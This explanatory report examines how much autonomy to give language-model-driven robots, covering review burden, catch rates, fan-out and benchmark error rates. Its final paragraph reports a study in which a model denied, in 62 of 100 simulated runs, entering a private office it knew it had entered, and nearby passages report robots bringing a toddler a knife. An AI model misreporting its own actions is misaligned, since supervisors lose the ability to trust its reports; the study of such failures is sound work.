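# How much autonomy to give robots driven by language models: human review, error rates and safety standards

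## What a language-model-driven robot is and what levels of autonomy mean

A language-model-driven robot is a robot whose task plan or movements come from a large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots, or from a model built on one. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *How Do We Research Human-Robot Interaction*, review 86 studies of such robots and start from the international standard ISO 8373, which defines any robot as a "programmed actuated mechanism with a degree of autonomy". Designers set that degree by choosing which decisions the robot makes alone and which a person makes, approves or can interrupt. Researchers describe the options as levels of autonomy, ranging from a person steering every movement to a robot working unwatched. Human control can stop a mistake before it does harm, but it takes someone's attention, and reviewers also miss mistakes.

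### From an instruction to a movement

In one task from *Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023), someone tells a mobile robot in an office kitchen to put the bowl in the microwave, but there are two bowls on the counter, one plastic and one metal. The person does not say which bowl to use, and the metal one could damage the microwave or start a fire.

In a typical design, an instruction passes through a planner, then a skill or movement model, then a motion controller. A separate safety controller can stop the robot. Wang and colleagues likewise found that, in the studies they reviewed, the language model usually plans and conventional robotics moves the body.

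The planner works on text. In the system of Ren and colleagues, it receives a list of the objects in view, the instruction and a few worked examples, and it writes four candidate next steps, such as putting the plastic bowl or the metal bowl in the microwave. The software adds a fifth option, "an option not listed here", and the model scores all five as if answering a multiple-choice question. Other planners rank ready-made skills by how likely each is to work in the scene, or write a short program that calls the robot's built-in functions; *Embodied Zero-Shot Task Planning via Hardware-Aware LLM-VLM Integration for Grounded Robotic Manipulation* (2026) lists both approaches. Most errors at this layer are errors of meaning, such as giving the metal bowl a high score, referring to an object that is not in the room, or calling a function that does not exist. The planner may also produce a step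 that sounds plausible but cannot be carried out, because the bowl is out of reach or the microwave door is shut.

Next, the robot has to turn "pick up the plastic bowl" into motion. It may run a ready-made skill or use a vision-language-action model, which turns camera images and an instruction directly into robot movements. Such a model produces short chunks of actions, such as joint targets, hand positions, and commands to open or close the gripper (*VoxelSBFL*, 2026). The robot carries out all or part of a chunk, and then the model produces another.

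A robot can fail to carry out a correct plan by grasping the wrong object or by mishandling the right one. *LIBERO-Safety* (2026), a set of safety tests for vision-language-action models, found that models often grasped the wrong object firmly and without collision, especially when several objects looked alike. *Benchmarking Vision-Language-Action Models on SO-101* (2026) separated failures of understanding from failures of execution, which included unstable grasps and endlessly repeated motions. Execution failures stayed high for every model in the comparison, including π0.5, which had the fewest failures of understanding.

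The model constantly receives new images, but *RoboDuo* (2026) points out that nothing in it checks whether the last step achieved its goal. If the bowl slips, the arm may continue to the microwave with an empty gripper. *Calibrated Predictive Safety for Heterogeneous Robots* (2026) notes that these models do not represent the consequences of an action and have no way to abstain from one. A robot that is supposed to ask for help therefore needs another component to detect when it is in trouble.

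The motion controller is older and simpler technology. It compares each joint's position with its target and adjusts the motor to close the gap. Its own errors are mechanical, such as lag or overshoot, and it follows bad commands as accurately as good ones. In the *LIBERO-Safety* tests, some models steered the arm into cramped positions where it could not continue, so the task failed even though the arm had hit nothing.

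The safety controller monitors a few physical conditions. It slows or halts the robot if someone presses the emergency stop or a joint moves too fast. These are safety functions, meaning their failure could immediately raise the risk of injury. A broken sensor or a badly chosen limit can make the controller fail, but its larger weakness in the kitchen is that it has no data about what bowls are made of, so it would not stop the robot from moving a metal bowl slowly towards a microwave. Some research systems also put checks in ordinary software around the movement model. *PhyAgentOS* (2026), for instance, validates the model's commands and restricts them to allowed ranges before they reach the hardware. Such a check catches an excessive command, but a fault in the software it shares with the model could disable both.

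Ren and colleagues tested a kitchen robot that received human help on ambiguous steps. It had a correct plan in 87% of trials and completed the task in 76%. So in about 11 of every 100 trials, the robot failed despite having a correct plan, and a person who checked only plans could not have prevented those failures.

Not every robot separates planning from control this cleanly, and a person can approve only what the robot presents in readable form. *Rethinking Safety for Generalist Robots* (2026) treats the separation of planner and controller as a natural one for safety. Under that split, a rule like "no metal in the microwave" belongs in the planner, in words, and limits on reach and force belong in the controller. Many newer designs blur the split. The planner in *Fast Plans, Faithful Actions* (2026) produces waypoints, each consisting of a target position for the joints, a gripper state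 and a duration, which a smaller model converts into continuous motion. Nobody reading those numbers would notice that they lead to the metal bowl. *RoboDuo* describes systems built on OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in which a single large model generates the movements, judges the result and issues the correction. It finds them too slow for controlling a physical robot, but if they become fast enough, there may be no separate plan for a person to review. *PhyAgentOS* notes that when one model does everything, a failed action gives little indication of whether the cause was perception, a poor choice of movement or the physics of carrying it out, which makes failures harder to diagnose.

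### Two meanings of collaboration

The word "collaboration" has two largely unrelated meanings in robotics. In industrial safety standards, a collaborative application is a task in which people and the moving robot share a space under specified safeguards. In research on language models, collaboration usually refers to shared decision-making. Wang and colleagues describe a shift towards "shared autonomy", in which person and machine divide the agency between them.

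Whether a robot works near people is separate from whether a person reviews its decisions. An arm that works beside a person at a bench may make every decision itself, while an operator in another city may approve each step of a robot that has no one near it. Physical safety and correct decisions therefore need different protections. In a kitchen, for example, a speed limit makes a collision with the cook less dangerous but doesn't help the robot select the right bowl, and having the robot ask which bowl to use doesn't protect the cook's hand if it is in the way.

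Sharing decisions between a robot and a person becomes a safety design pattern when designers divide authority between them by a consistent rule. The rule must specify what triggers the person's involvement, what the person sees and may do, and what the robot does if no answer comes. Ren and colleagues specify most of this. Their robot uses conformal prediction, a statistical method that turns the planner's scores into a set of answers containing the right one with a chosen probability. The robot acts if the set contains exactly one option. If it contains several, the robot presents them to the person, who picks one or halts the operation. Because the rule is explicit, an experimenter can count how often it brings a person in and how often the result is right. A user who happens to shout a correction is also collaborating, but a designer could not quantify how much protection that gives.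 The paper assumes that help is always faithful, so it leaves open what happens when the person is careless or absent.

The patterns also differ in when the user checks or corrects the robot. Among the systems in the review by Wang and colleagues, GenComUI draws the language model's plan so that the user has time to think it over and verify it before anything moves. LILAC takes corrections in ordinary language while the arm is moving, so the user has to notice a problem and put the correction into words in time.

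### Earlier scales of autonomy

The idea of grading automation is much older than language models. Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, studied how people and computers should divide the control of underwater vehicles and their arms. Their ten-level scale begins with a computer that offers no assistance. At successively higher levels, the computer offers a set of options, narrows them down, suggests one, carries out its suggestion if the person approves, and then carries it out unless the person vetoes it within a limited time. Near the top, it acts first and tells the person afterwards always, only on request, or only if it decides to, depending on the level.

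Two decades later, Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, divided the work into four stages: acquiring information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. Each stage can be anywhere from fully manual to fully automatic, so one system can combine several levels. In the kitchen, the stages would be filming the counter, recognising that one bowl is metal, choosing a bowl and moving it. The model's first criterion for choosing a level is the effect on human performance, followed by the automation's reliability and the consequences of its decisions and actions.

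Beer, Fisk and Rogers adapted this tradition to robots in *Toward a Psychological Framework for Levels of Robot Autonomy in Human-Robot Interaction*, the technical report behind their 2014 article. They define autonomy as the extent to which a robot can sense its environment, plan and act towards a goal "with little or no external control". Either a person or the robot may set the goal. Their ten-point framework runs from teleoperation to full autonomy. They ask designers to start with the task and its surroundings, then consider factors such as the user's trust, workload and awareness of the situation.

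Beer and colleagues also criticised the scales they built on. Sheridan and Verplank's levels deal mainly with choosing and acting and give little attention to how the machine gathers information, while the model of Parasuraman and colleagues leaves the middle of each range vague. *Taxonomy of Robot Autonomy for Human Robot Interaction* has since raised a similar objection to Beer and colleagues' own framework, counting it among the taxonomies that reduce autonomy to a single dimension, the amount of human involvement. The objection is conceptually fair, since a robot can be clever and closely supervised at once, but a designer deciding where to put a human check still needs to settle the amount and timing of human involvement.

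### Six levels for language-model-driven robots

Six levels are enough to separate the main ways of placing that check.

| Level | Who does what | The two bowls |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Direct teleoperation | A person steers the robot throughout. | The operator guides the gripper to the plastic bowl. |
| 2. Step approval | The robot proposes each step, and a person approves it before the robot acts. | The robot proposes picking up the metal bowl. The person refuses, and the robot proposes the plastic one. |
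| 3. Plan approval | A person checks or edits the whole plan once, and the robot then carries it out. | The person changes "metal bowl" to "plastic bowl" in the list of steps and leaves the rest to the robot. |
| 4. Help on request | The robot acts alone and asks only when it judges that it needs help. | The robot asks which bowl to use, provided its scores leave both in play. |
| 5. Supervised autonomy | The robot acts alone while a person watches and may step in. | The person sees the metal bowl in the gripper and has to stop the robot before the microwave starts. |
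| 6. Full autonomy | The robot acts with nobody watching or on call. | Whichever bowl the robot picks goes in. |

How well a person can catch mistakes depends a good deal on the details of the interface. Plan approval works in the table because the plan names the metal bowl. If the plan says only "pick up the bowl", the person may approve it without noticing that it doesn't specify which bowl, and the movement model then makes that choice. Step approval has the same weakness, but the person gets another chance to catch the mistake when the robot next stops with a bowl in its gripper. Under help on request, the danger is that the planner scores the metal bowl far above the plastic one, so the robot won't ask for help. A supervisor could still catch that mistake, and could also see the bowl slip, which no plan would have predicted.

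A higher autonomy level does not always mean less work for the person. Someone who watches a robot all afternoon under supervised autonomy may give it far more attention than someone who reads one plan and walks away.

Published labels are often coarser than those in the table. Wang and colleagues sort their studies into teleoperation, semi-autonomy and full autonomy. Their teleoperation group includes a study in which an experimenter approved the language model's replies before the robot spoke them, which is step approval in the table. Their semi-autonomous group combines studies in which people correct a robot in motion with studies in which people select what it will say, although the two jobs have very different demands.

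A single robot can be at several levels at once. If the owner of a kitchen robot approves its plan and then watches the arm at work, planning is at level 3 and movement at level 5. Stopping is at level 6 in one respect, because the safety controller halts the arm without asking anyone, as it should when a hand is in the way. Describing this robot as "semi-autonomous" would leave out these differences, which a safety engineer needs to know. The robot of Ren and colleagues was at level 4 for planning, but once the person had answered, a low-level module carried out the step without further questions. Their statistical guarantee covers the choice of step and assumes that the robot can execute it. *Toward Autonomous Clinics*, on robots in medical care, recommends reporting separately what the robot does, what the AI recommends, how far the work proceeds without input, and who approves and overrides,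 so that a single label does not hide the differences.

### Measures of attention and error

Review burden is the human attention that a level of autonomy requires. Researchers measure it as time, as the share of decisions that a person reviews, or as rated workload. These measures can give different results. For example, twenty quick approvals may take as long as one careful reading of a plan but feel quite different. Some of the burden comes before the robot starts work. Ren and colleagues needed 400 labelled examples to calibrate their system, which took about four hours for multi-step tasks and an hour and a half for single-step tasks.

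The help rate is the share of steps or tasks in which the robot asks a person for help, and the two measures can differ widely. In 50 trials of sorting toy food on a table, Ren and colleagues' robot asked for help on 58% of steps, but at least once in 92% of trials. A person who can answer from another room may care mostly about the number of questions. For someone who hoped to leave the house, the 92% figure is more relevant because the robot rarely got through a trial without asking for help.

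The catch rate is the share of the robot's errors that a reviewer notices and stops. Measuring it requires knowing which proposals were wrong, so experimenters often plant errors. The catch rate doesn't count correct proposals that an overcautious reviewer blocks. Blocking them wastes time and may make the reviewer less willing to keep checking.

The residual error rate is the share of tasks that still go wrong after human review. For Ren and colleagues' kitchen robot, it was 24%, with a help rate of 67%. Without help, 49% of tasks failed. The robot's questions thus roughly halved the failures, under the favourable assumption that the person always answered correctly.

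Many experiments also use NASA-TLX, a standard questionnaire on perceived workload. After a task, participants rate its mental, physical and time demands, their own performance, their effort and their frustration. Researchers combine these ratings into a score, which this report gives on a scale from 0 to 100. Because the score measures how demanding the work felt, a supervisor who stopped paying attention may well report a low one.

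## How review effort and errors trade off in theory

A reviewer can stop a robot's mistakes but can also spoil a good plan. Simple arithmetic on these two effects shows when extra review makes a robot more reliable and when it only takes more time.

### The residual error rate

Suppose a person reviews every task before the robot starts, as in plan approval. Let p be the robot's error rate, meaning the share of tasks it would get wrong alone, and let c be the reviewer's catch rate. The reviewer misses a share 1 − c of the errors, so missed errors make up p(1 − c) of all tasks. The robot would have got the remaining 1 − p of tasks right. If the reviewer spoils a share f of those, for example by changing the plastic bowl to the metal one, another (1 − p)f go wrong. Together:

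residual error rate = p(1 − c) + (1 − p)f

The formula assumes that the reviewer corrects every error they catch. If they only stop the robot, they prevent the harm but leave the task unfinished. The formula also leaves out failures that happen after the review, such as a dropped bowl.

Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, use the first term for checks on software agents: the chance of a wrong output times the chance that the checker accepts it. They recommend separately measuring the chance that the checker accepts a wrong output, because the checker's overall accuracy can hide it. For example, if a robot gets 95% of tasks right, a reviewer who approves everything unread makes the right decision 95% of the time but has a catch rate of zero.

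Reviewing every plan reduces errors only if the reviewer catches more errors than they introduce, that is, if pc is larger than (1 − p)f, where p is the robot's error rate, c is the share of errors the reviewer catches and f is the share of correct plans the reviewer spoils. With a 5% error rate and a catch rate of 0.9, the reviewer must spoil fewer than about 4.7% of correct plans. If a software update lowers the robot's error rate to 1%, that limit falls to about 0.9%. A reviewer who spoils 1% of correct plans would therefore have cut the error rate from 5% to 1.45% before the update, but would raise it from 1% to 1.09% afterward.

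A second reviewer helps less if both reviewers work from the same information. Two reviewers who each miss 10% of errors would together miss 1% if their mistakes were unrelated. But if the plan lists only "bowl", the second reviewer is no more likely than the first to notice that the robot will take the metal one. Wang, Wen and colleagues make the general point that a second check helps only by catching errors the first one missed.

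### A worked example

The figures in this example are invented. A robot does 1,000 tasks a day and gets 50 of them wrong. A review takes 30 seconds, and at first the reviewer never spoils a correct plan, so f = 0.

Reviewing all 1,000 tasks takes 30,000 seconds, or 8.3 hours. With a catch rate of 0.9, the reviewer stops 45 errors and 5 remain.

Now suppose that some signal, such as the planner's own uncertainty, picks out 200 tasks that contain 40 of the 50 errors. Reviewing only those takes 1.7 hours. The reviewer catches 36 errors and misses 4, so 14 go through, including the 10 in the unreviewed tasks. If the 200 tasks were picked at random, they would contain only about 10 errors, and about 41 of the 50 would go through.

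The reviewer therefore catches 36 errors in the first 1.7 hours and only 9 more in the other 6.7 hours of a full review, or about one every 44 minutes. The extra time may still be worthwhile if the reviewer stays alert. But if a full day of reviewing tires them and their catch rate falls to 0.7, full review leaves 15 errors, one more than the selective review.

Now suppose the reviewer introduces an error into 1% of the correct plans they check. Full review covers 950 correct plans and so adds 9.5 errors, while selective review covers only 160 and adds 1.6.

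| Tasks reviewed | Hours a day | Errors left if f = 0 | Errors left if f = 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 50 | 50 |
| All 1,000, catch rate 0.9 | 8.3 | 5 | 14.5 |
| All 1,000, catch rate 0.7 | 8.3 | 15 | 24.5 |
| 200 selected, catch rate 0.9 | 1.7 | 14 | 15.6 |

When f is 1%, even an alert reviewer catches only about one more error a day by spending the extra 6.7 hours. To do better than selective review, someone who checks everything must keep a catch rate above about 88%, compared with 72% when f is zero.

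Some decline in the catch rate is plausible, since 8.3 hours is longer than a normal shift. *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs* (Cummings and Mitchell, 2008), a paper on people supervising several drones, cites studies in which operators performed significantly worse when they were busy more than 70% of the time. The selective reviewer is busy for about a fifth of an eight-hour shift. But a light load has its own risk, since the paper notes that boredom and complacency also reduce people's awareness of what is going on. Experiments with people are needed to measure how far catch rates fall, as are tests of robots that request help, to find out whether a robot can pick out its own risky tasks.

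### Errors in long tasks

The example treats each task as a single decision, but a robot clearing a kitchen takes dozens of steps. If each step is 99% reliable and errors are independent, a run of 69 steps is more likely than not to contain at least one error.

Not every error ruins a run, since someone may notice and fix it in time. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* models a run as clean, contaminated by an error, or irreversibly failed. At each step, a clean run has a 3% chance of becoming contaminated, and a contaminated run has a 5% chance of failing for good. Without repairs, about 10% of runs survive 100 steps. If contaminated runs also have a 25% chance of recovering at each step, about 60% survive. The numbers are illustrative, but they show why the timing of review matters as well as its quality. Under plan approval, the reviewer cannot repair a run after the robot starts, while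 step approval and supervised autonomy offer many chances to do so, each of which requires attention.

### How many robots one person can supervise

The hours that selective review saves could go to other robots. Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, introduced a measure called fan-out to estimate how many robots one person can operate at once. It depends on neglect time, which is how long a robot can run unaided before its performance drops below an acceptable level, and interaction effort, which is roughly the time the person then needs to put it right:

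fan-out = (neglect time + interaction effort) / interaction effort

If a robot runs for nine minutes and then needs one minute of attention, it takes up a tenth of a person's time, so in theory one person can handle 10 such robots (a fan-out of 10).

The level of autonomy changes both quantities. If a robot under step approval takes 20 seconds over each step and the person needs 10 seconds to check the next one, the fan-out is 3. Under plan approval, a robot that works for ten minutes on a plan that took 30 seconds to read has a fan-out of 21. Under supervised autonomy, neglect time is how long the supervisor can look away without losing the chance to stop a mistake. Only a few seconds may pass between the gripper closing on the metal bowl and the microwave starting, so a person may be able to watch only one or two such robots, even though each rarely needs correcting.

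These figures are upper limits. One person can attend to ten robots that each need one minute in every ten only if the robots take turns perfectly and the person is always busy. When two robots need help at once, one has to wait, and the person has no spare time to catch up. If the running times and attention times vary randomly around their averages, then by standard queueing theory about 2.5 of the ten robots will be standing still at any moment, and the average wait before the person gets to a request will be two minutes.

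Cummings and Mitchell therefore add waiting time to the formula:

fan-out = neglect time / (interaction time + waiting time) + 1

An average wait of one minute lowers the fan-out in the example from 10 to 5.5. Waiting time includes both time in the queue and the time before the operator notices that a robot needs help. Cummings and Mitchell estimated these waits in a simulation where each operator supervised four military drones. Including the waits lowered the predicted number of drones per operator by up to 67%, mainly because of delays in noticing problems. The prediction still fell by 36% in a highly automated version, which should have shortened the queues.

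Adding robots also makes each one harder to help, because the operator has to choose which one to attend to and work out what has happened to it since they last looked. Olsen and Goodrich suspected that regaining this context was the largest limit on fan-out, however capable the robots were. They also observed that operators who distrust a robot step in sooner, which shortens its neglect time. *Fan-Out Revisited* (Perkins, Johnson and colleagues, 2025) separates the time a robot can run alone from the time its operator thinks it can. In that study, the two most common fan-out models both overestimated how many robots a person could handle, and the overestimate grew as operators misjudged the robot's ability more. Making a robot more capable may therefore save little attention until its users learn how far they can rely on it.

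Hospital delivery robots are a current example of robots queuing for people, because someone has to load each robot, receive the delivery and sometimes clean the machine. Siwek and Świetlicka (2026), in *When Hospital Robots Ask Staff for Help*, simulated this using 33,079 recorded transport requests from a university hospital. A rule that chose robots so as to reduce late deliveries tended to use them when people were too busy to help. Under that rule, 46% of robot missions started when none of the staff who carry items around the hospital was idle, compared with 18% when the simulation assigned robots at random. Sending a robot only when staff were free halved the calls to staff and reduced lateness, mostly because the hospital then used fewer robots.

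Siwek and Świetlicka (2026), in *A State Based Dispatch Controller for Hospital Delivery Robots*, had earlier simulated a pair of robots that needed 56.4 minutes of staff support per day per 100 beds. Staff had 11.5 fewer minutes of idle time per day per 100 beds, counting only breaks of at least ten minutes. Both simulations use assumed handling times, and the support was physical work rather than review of decisions. But a robot that needs its plans approved would take up the same people's time.

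### Expected harm

So far we have treated all errors as equal. *What “Safe Robot” Means* (Rachman, Lemon and Brady, 2026) gives the example of a robot that makes 10,000 movements a day and acts as intended 99% of the time. Its 100 daily mistakes could be costly in a factory and deadly in a hospital. Reviewing a day's movements at 30 seconds each would take 83 hours, so nobody could check them all. A designer has to choose what a person checks, and the number of errors is a poor basis for that choice because it doesn't measure how much harm they do.

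Expected harm is a better basis. It is the probability of each kind of error multiplied by the damage that error does, added up over all kinds. In the invented example, suppose 48 of the 50 daily errors waste $2 each. In the other two, the robot puts metal in a microwave and causes $1,000 of damage each time. Without review, the errors cost $2,096 a day.

Suppose also that only 20 tasks a day involve the microwave. Checking just those takes ten minutes and, with a catch rate of 0.9, cuts the expected cost to $296 a day, although about 48 errors remain. Full review would leave only 5 errors, but it would take 8.3 hours and lower the cost only slightly more, to $210. Reviewing the 200 tasks where the planner is least certain could be far more expensive. If the planner is confident about the metal bowl, both microwave errors may be among the ten errors outside those 200 tasks, in which case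 the 14 remaining errors would cost $2,024.

So it makes sense to set autonomy task by task, according to expected harm. The same hospital robot might deliver towels unsupervised but wait for approval before handing over medicine. The designer should also consider how easily someone can undo a mistake. Staff can move towels left in the wrong room, but a patient may swallow the wrong tablet before anyone notices.

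Putting a money value on injuries is much harder than in this example, and severe errors may be too rare for anyone to estimate their probability well. But even a rough ranking of tasks by their worst plausible outcome would pick out the microwave, while a ranking by the planner's uncertainty might not.

### Evidence from software agents

Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *READY or Not*, a study published in September 2026, put numbers on the trade-off between review and reliability for software agents. They gave 16 AI systems the same 750 questions about patients' medical records, such as whether a patient in intensive care developed a kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan. Each system gave a verdict and stated its confidence. The READY method accepts verdicts above a confidence threshold and sends the rest to a human reviewer. If r is the share of cases sent for review, then:

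reliability = (1 − r) × accuracy of the accepted verdicts + r × success rate of review

The success rate of review is the share of reviewed cases that end up right, so it reflects both the catch rate and the reviewer's own mistakes. Chatrath and colleagues assumed a rate of 90% for their main results rather than measuring it, then repeated the analysis with other values. For each value, they looked for the smallest amount of review that would meet each of 31 reliability targets, and averaged the results over all targets and systems.

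| Assumed success rate of review | Average share of cases needing review |
|---|---|
| 80% | 76.3% |
| 85% | 65.1% |
| 90% | 53.0% |
| 95% | 44.6% |
| 100% | 38.9% |

Less accurate reviewers therefore have to review more cases. Sending a case to a person improves reliability only by the difference between the person's success rate and the system's, so when the difference is small, people have to review many cases to reach the target. With reviewers who succeed 80% of the time, 311 of the 496 combinations of system and target ended with a person reviewing every case. In a real workplace, the additional cases could tire the reviewers and lower their success rate further, which would require even more review.

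The study also compared two systems of nearly equal accuracy. Without review, GPT-5.4 was right in 72.8% of cases and Claude Sonnet 5 in 72.5%. To meet a reliability target of 76%, GPT-5.4 needed review in 39.2% of cases and Sonnet 5 in 29.6%. The difference came from how well each system's confidence separated its right answers from its wrong ones. Given one right and one wrong answer, Sonnet 5 had higher confidence in the right one about 68% of the time, compared with 60% for GPT-5.4 and 50% expected by chance.

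The exact size of that gap should be treated with some caution. Many systems used only a few distinct confidence values, so a small change in the target could make the share of reviewed cases jump. Qwen-3.7-Plus and MiniMax-M3 were equally accurate, and Qwen's confidence was more informative, yet Qwen needed review in 61.9% of cases against MiniMax's 33.9% because its nearest usable threshold overshot the target. When Chatrath and colleagues also counted serious faults in procedure as failures, the gap between GPT-5.4 and Sonnet 5 shrank, with GPT-5.4 needing 46.9% review and Sonnet 5 needing 41.6%, even though Sonnet 5 was about three percentage points less accurate by this stricter measure.

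The general relationships should hold for robots too. How much review a robot needs depends on both its success rate and whether its uncertain cases are the ones it gets wrong. As long as reviewers do better than the robot does on the tasks it handles alone, the combined system cannot be more reliable than the reviewers. In the main READY analysis that limit was 90%, so no system could have reached 95% however many cases people checked.

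The percentages do not carry over to robots, because a target of 76% would be far too low for a robot that handles hot pans near people. The main analysis also gives every wrong verdict the same weight. The READY method can add a limit on severe losses, such as the average loss in the worst 1% of cases, but estimating these losses takes a lot of data. Chatrath and colleagues used half of their cases to choose the thresholds and the other 375 to test them, so the worst 1% of the test cases would be about four.

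Timing is the biggest difference. A wrong verdict about a medical record can wait until a reviewer gets to it, and the review does not change what the system did, so Chatrath and colleagues could try many thresholds on the same saved answers. Plan approval is fairly similar, because the plan also waits. With step approval, help on request and supervised autonomy, each intervention changes what the robot sees and does next. A designer can therefore use saved plans to compare rules for choosing which plans a person should check. To find out whether approving each step works better than watching, the designer has to run the robot with a person involved, or use a good simulation of both.

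## Error rates of robots tested without a supervisor

Without human review, current robots fail anywhere from less than 1% of the time when picking goods in some warehouses to 100% of the time on some household chores in simulation. Some of these failures come from errors in planning and others from errors in movement.

### Planning errors and execution errors

Eze and Crick (2026), in *Verify2Act*, measured the two kinds of error separately on a small robot arm with a camera and four coloured blocks. The arm could put a block in a bin, on top of another block or beside one. It attempted six tasks, including "Put the red block to the left of the blue block", ten times each. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, looked at the scene and wrote three candidate plans.

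Before the arm moved, a second model, the world model, predicted how the scene would change after each step of each plan. A third model, the critic, checked whether each predicted scene could follow from the one before and whether the final scene met the goal. The arm then carried out the best plan that passed. If none passed, GPT-4o could revise its plans up to twice. If still none passed, the arm carried out the best unverified plan.

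Eze and Crick compared this system with three others that used the same planner and movement skills. One carried out GPT-4o's first plan without checking it, one checked plans by generating pictures of the outcome, and one used an older world model. Each had 60 attempts.

| System | Completed | Failed with a wrong plan | Failed with a correct plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| No check | 32 | 4 | 24 |
| Generated pictures | 28 | 4 | 28 |
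| Older world model | 37 | 3 | 20 |
| Verify2Act | 50 | 0 | 10 |

(For the unchecked system, the paper puts execution failures at 43.3%, or 26 attempts, but that row would then add up to 62. The table uses the figure that fits the total.)

Across the four systems, 93 of 240 attempts failed, 82 of them despite a correct plan. GPT-4o's unchecked plans were correct 93.3% of the time. A person with perfect judgement who reviewed every plan could have prevented at most 4 of GPT-4o's 28 failures, lowering its failure rate from 47% to 40%. Reviewing plans does not prevent errors in carrying them out, such as the arm dropping the block.

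Verify2Act raised the share of correct plans to 100%, but that accounts for only 4 of its 18 extra successes. The other 14 came from fewer errors in carrying out the plans. This is odd because all four systems used the same skills and the world model does not represent the robot's arm. Perhaps the critic tended to choose plans that were easier to carry out, or conditions differed between runs. Either way, the experiment is better evidence that a checker can catch wrong plans than that it can raise overall success by 30 percentage points.

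Even with Verify2Act, only 82.5% of individual steps succeeded. At that rate, a correct three-step plan would succeed about 56% of the time if failures are independent.

On the real arm, Verify2Act's critic accepted every plan that the arm carried out, so the rule about unverified plans never applied. With the older world model, 38% of plans ran unverified. These succeeded slightly more often than the verified ones (67% against 59%), so that critic's approval did little to predict success. Running an unverified plan is harmless when the worst outcome is a misplaced block. In a kitchen, a robot that has run out of attempts should stop or ask someone for help. The same checker would then trigger requests for help.

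### Scores on household and office tasks

The planner's performance is easier to judge on a robot without an arm. *Butter-Bench* (Sharrock, Petersson and colleagues, 2025), a test from the company Andon Labs, put language models in charge of a small wheeled robot in an office. The models chose actions such as driving, taking a photo, going to a point on the map or sending a message. Each model tried six pass-or-fail tasks related to delivering butter, five times each.

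Gemini 2.5 Pro scored highest at 40%, followed by Claude Opus 4.1 at 37% and GPT-5 at 30%. Three people who steered the same robot remotely with the same tools, without knowing the tasks or the office layout beforehand, averaged 95%, but they were slower than the models.

Many of the failures involved interactions with people. None of the models detected that the recipient had left their desk, and they waited for confirmation that someone had taken the butter in only 10% of runs. Grok 4 sent the robot back to its charger six seconds after announcing the delivery. These failures are a bad sign for systems that rely on the robot to request help, because the robot must detect when it needs a person.

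Those models are now more than a year old. Newer ones can steer a whole humanoid, but their success varies greatly between tasks, according to Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026). In the November test, each model practised ten tasks with a simulated humanoid, then had ten scored attempts at each in new rooms. GPT-6.2 Astra completed 61 of 100 attempts, ahead of Claude Fable 5.2 with 43. Astra succeeded in all ten attempts at each of three tasks: playing a melody on a toy piano, adding on an abacus and fitting a part onto a cart. But in 90 attempts by all the models together, they put only five dishes in the dishwasher rack and no laundry in the washing machine. Astra's overall score of 71 out of 100 includes partial credit, so the 61% is a better guide to how often it finishes a job.

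Error rates can vary greatly with the choice of tasks. Robots' Last Exam, also released in November 2026, covers ten workplace scenarios, including making milk tea and working a till. Astra and Fable both scored zero on its manipulation part, according to Sina Tech's *具身操控双双封0！这份考卷把Fable、Astra丢进真实职场「做奶茶、打咖啡、当收银」* (2026).

Toropov (2026), in *Modern LLMs as robot control policies*, tested GPT-6 Astra on a real two-armed robot for the data company Toloka. When Astra picked from a menu of preset motions described in text, it succeeded 25% of the time on the simpler of two tests. When it steered the arms directly from camera images, it succeeded 90% of the time on the harder one. This is a company's own trial of one set-up, but it suggests a trade-off between success rate and human review, because a person could have read and approved the preset motions, whereas direct steering leaves much less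 to approve.

One compromise is to keep the readable plan and add an automatic monitor. Le Fil Robotique's *Astra peut-il résoudre RoboMME sans exploser le budget ?* (2026) describes a system in which GPT-6 Astra chooses a subgoal, the vision-language-action model π0.5 carries it out, and a small third model checks after each burst of movement whether the subgoal has been reached. The system completed 79% of episodes on RoboMME, a set of manipulation tasks that require memory. A version with an oracle, a source of answers that no real robot would have, did only about five points better. Even that version failed roughly one episode in six, and better planning alone may not prevent many of those failures.

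Robots built for one narrow job do much better. *Where Autonomy Works* (Rivière and Denain, 2026) reviewed real robots task by task in February 2026. Roboticists interviewed for the review put the success rate for warehouse picking and unloading above 99%, and one robot folded more than 850 napkins in 24 hours with a 99.4% success rate and no human intervention. The company Physical Intelligence reported 95% for folding T-shirts and shorts, 75% for harder items such as jeans, and an average of about 52% on a set of difficult chores that included using a key. Reliability fell as objects and surroundings became more varied. A success rate measured in a warehouse is therefore a poor guide to performance in a home, where nobody has arranged the room to suit the robot.

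### Unfinished tasks, damage and danger to people

Most of these scores count every failure the same. In one Butter-Bench run, Claude Opus 4.1 had to identify which package held the butter. It suspected the right bag, became disoriented while turning for a better look, and gave up. The run got the same score as a confident wrong answer would have. If a robot gives up safely or leaves laundry on a chair, its owner loses some time but can finish the job later. A high rate of such failures makes a robot less useful, but it isn't a reason to have someone watch it.

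Human help comes too late once a robot has caused damage. Sharrock and colleagues saw models drive their wheeled robot off stairs. Telling the model that it had wheels made it avoid stairs, but nobody could list every such limitation for a more complex machine. In another case, the model tried to warn people about the stairs, moved closer to take a photo, and drove off the edge. A reviewer might well have approved that plan, so the robot needed a sensor that stops the wheels at a drop. Rivière and Denain point out that the timing of cooking also makes errors impossible to recover from. A check before each irreversible step would help more there than a review of the finished dish.

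In *Helpful, Honest, and Harmless Robots*, Bhamidipaty, Robson and colleagues tested five current Claude models in December 2026 on six everyday scenarios, first as written hypotheticals and then with the models controlling a simulated robot. The models nearly always behaved safely in writing, but in the simulator they often misunderstood their surroundings, and Claude Haiku 5.5 brought a toddler a knife in 30 of 100 runs. The scenarios were designed to provoke failures, so 30% is not an estimate of how often this would happen in a home.

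Plan approval may not catch an error of this kind. If the model has mistaken the knife for something else, its written plan is likely to contain the same mistake and look harmless, so the reviewer would need to see the camera image. A supervisor also cannot rely on the robot's account afterwards. In 62 of 100 runs in the same study, Claude Fable 5.1 denied having entered a private office, although it knew or suspected that it had.

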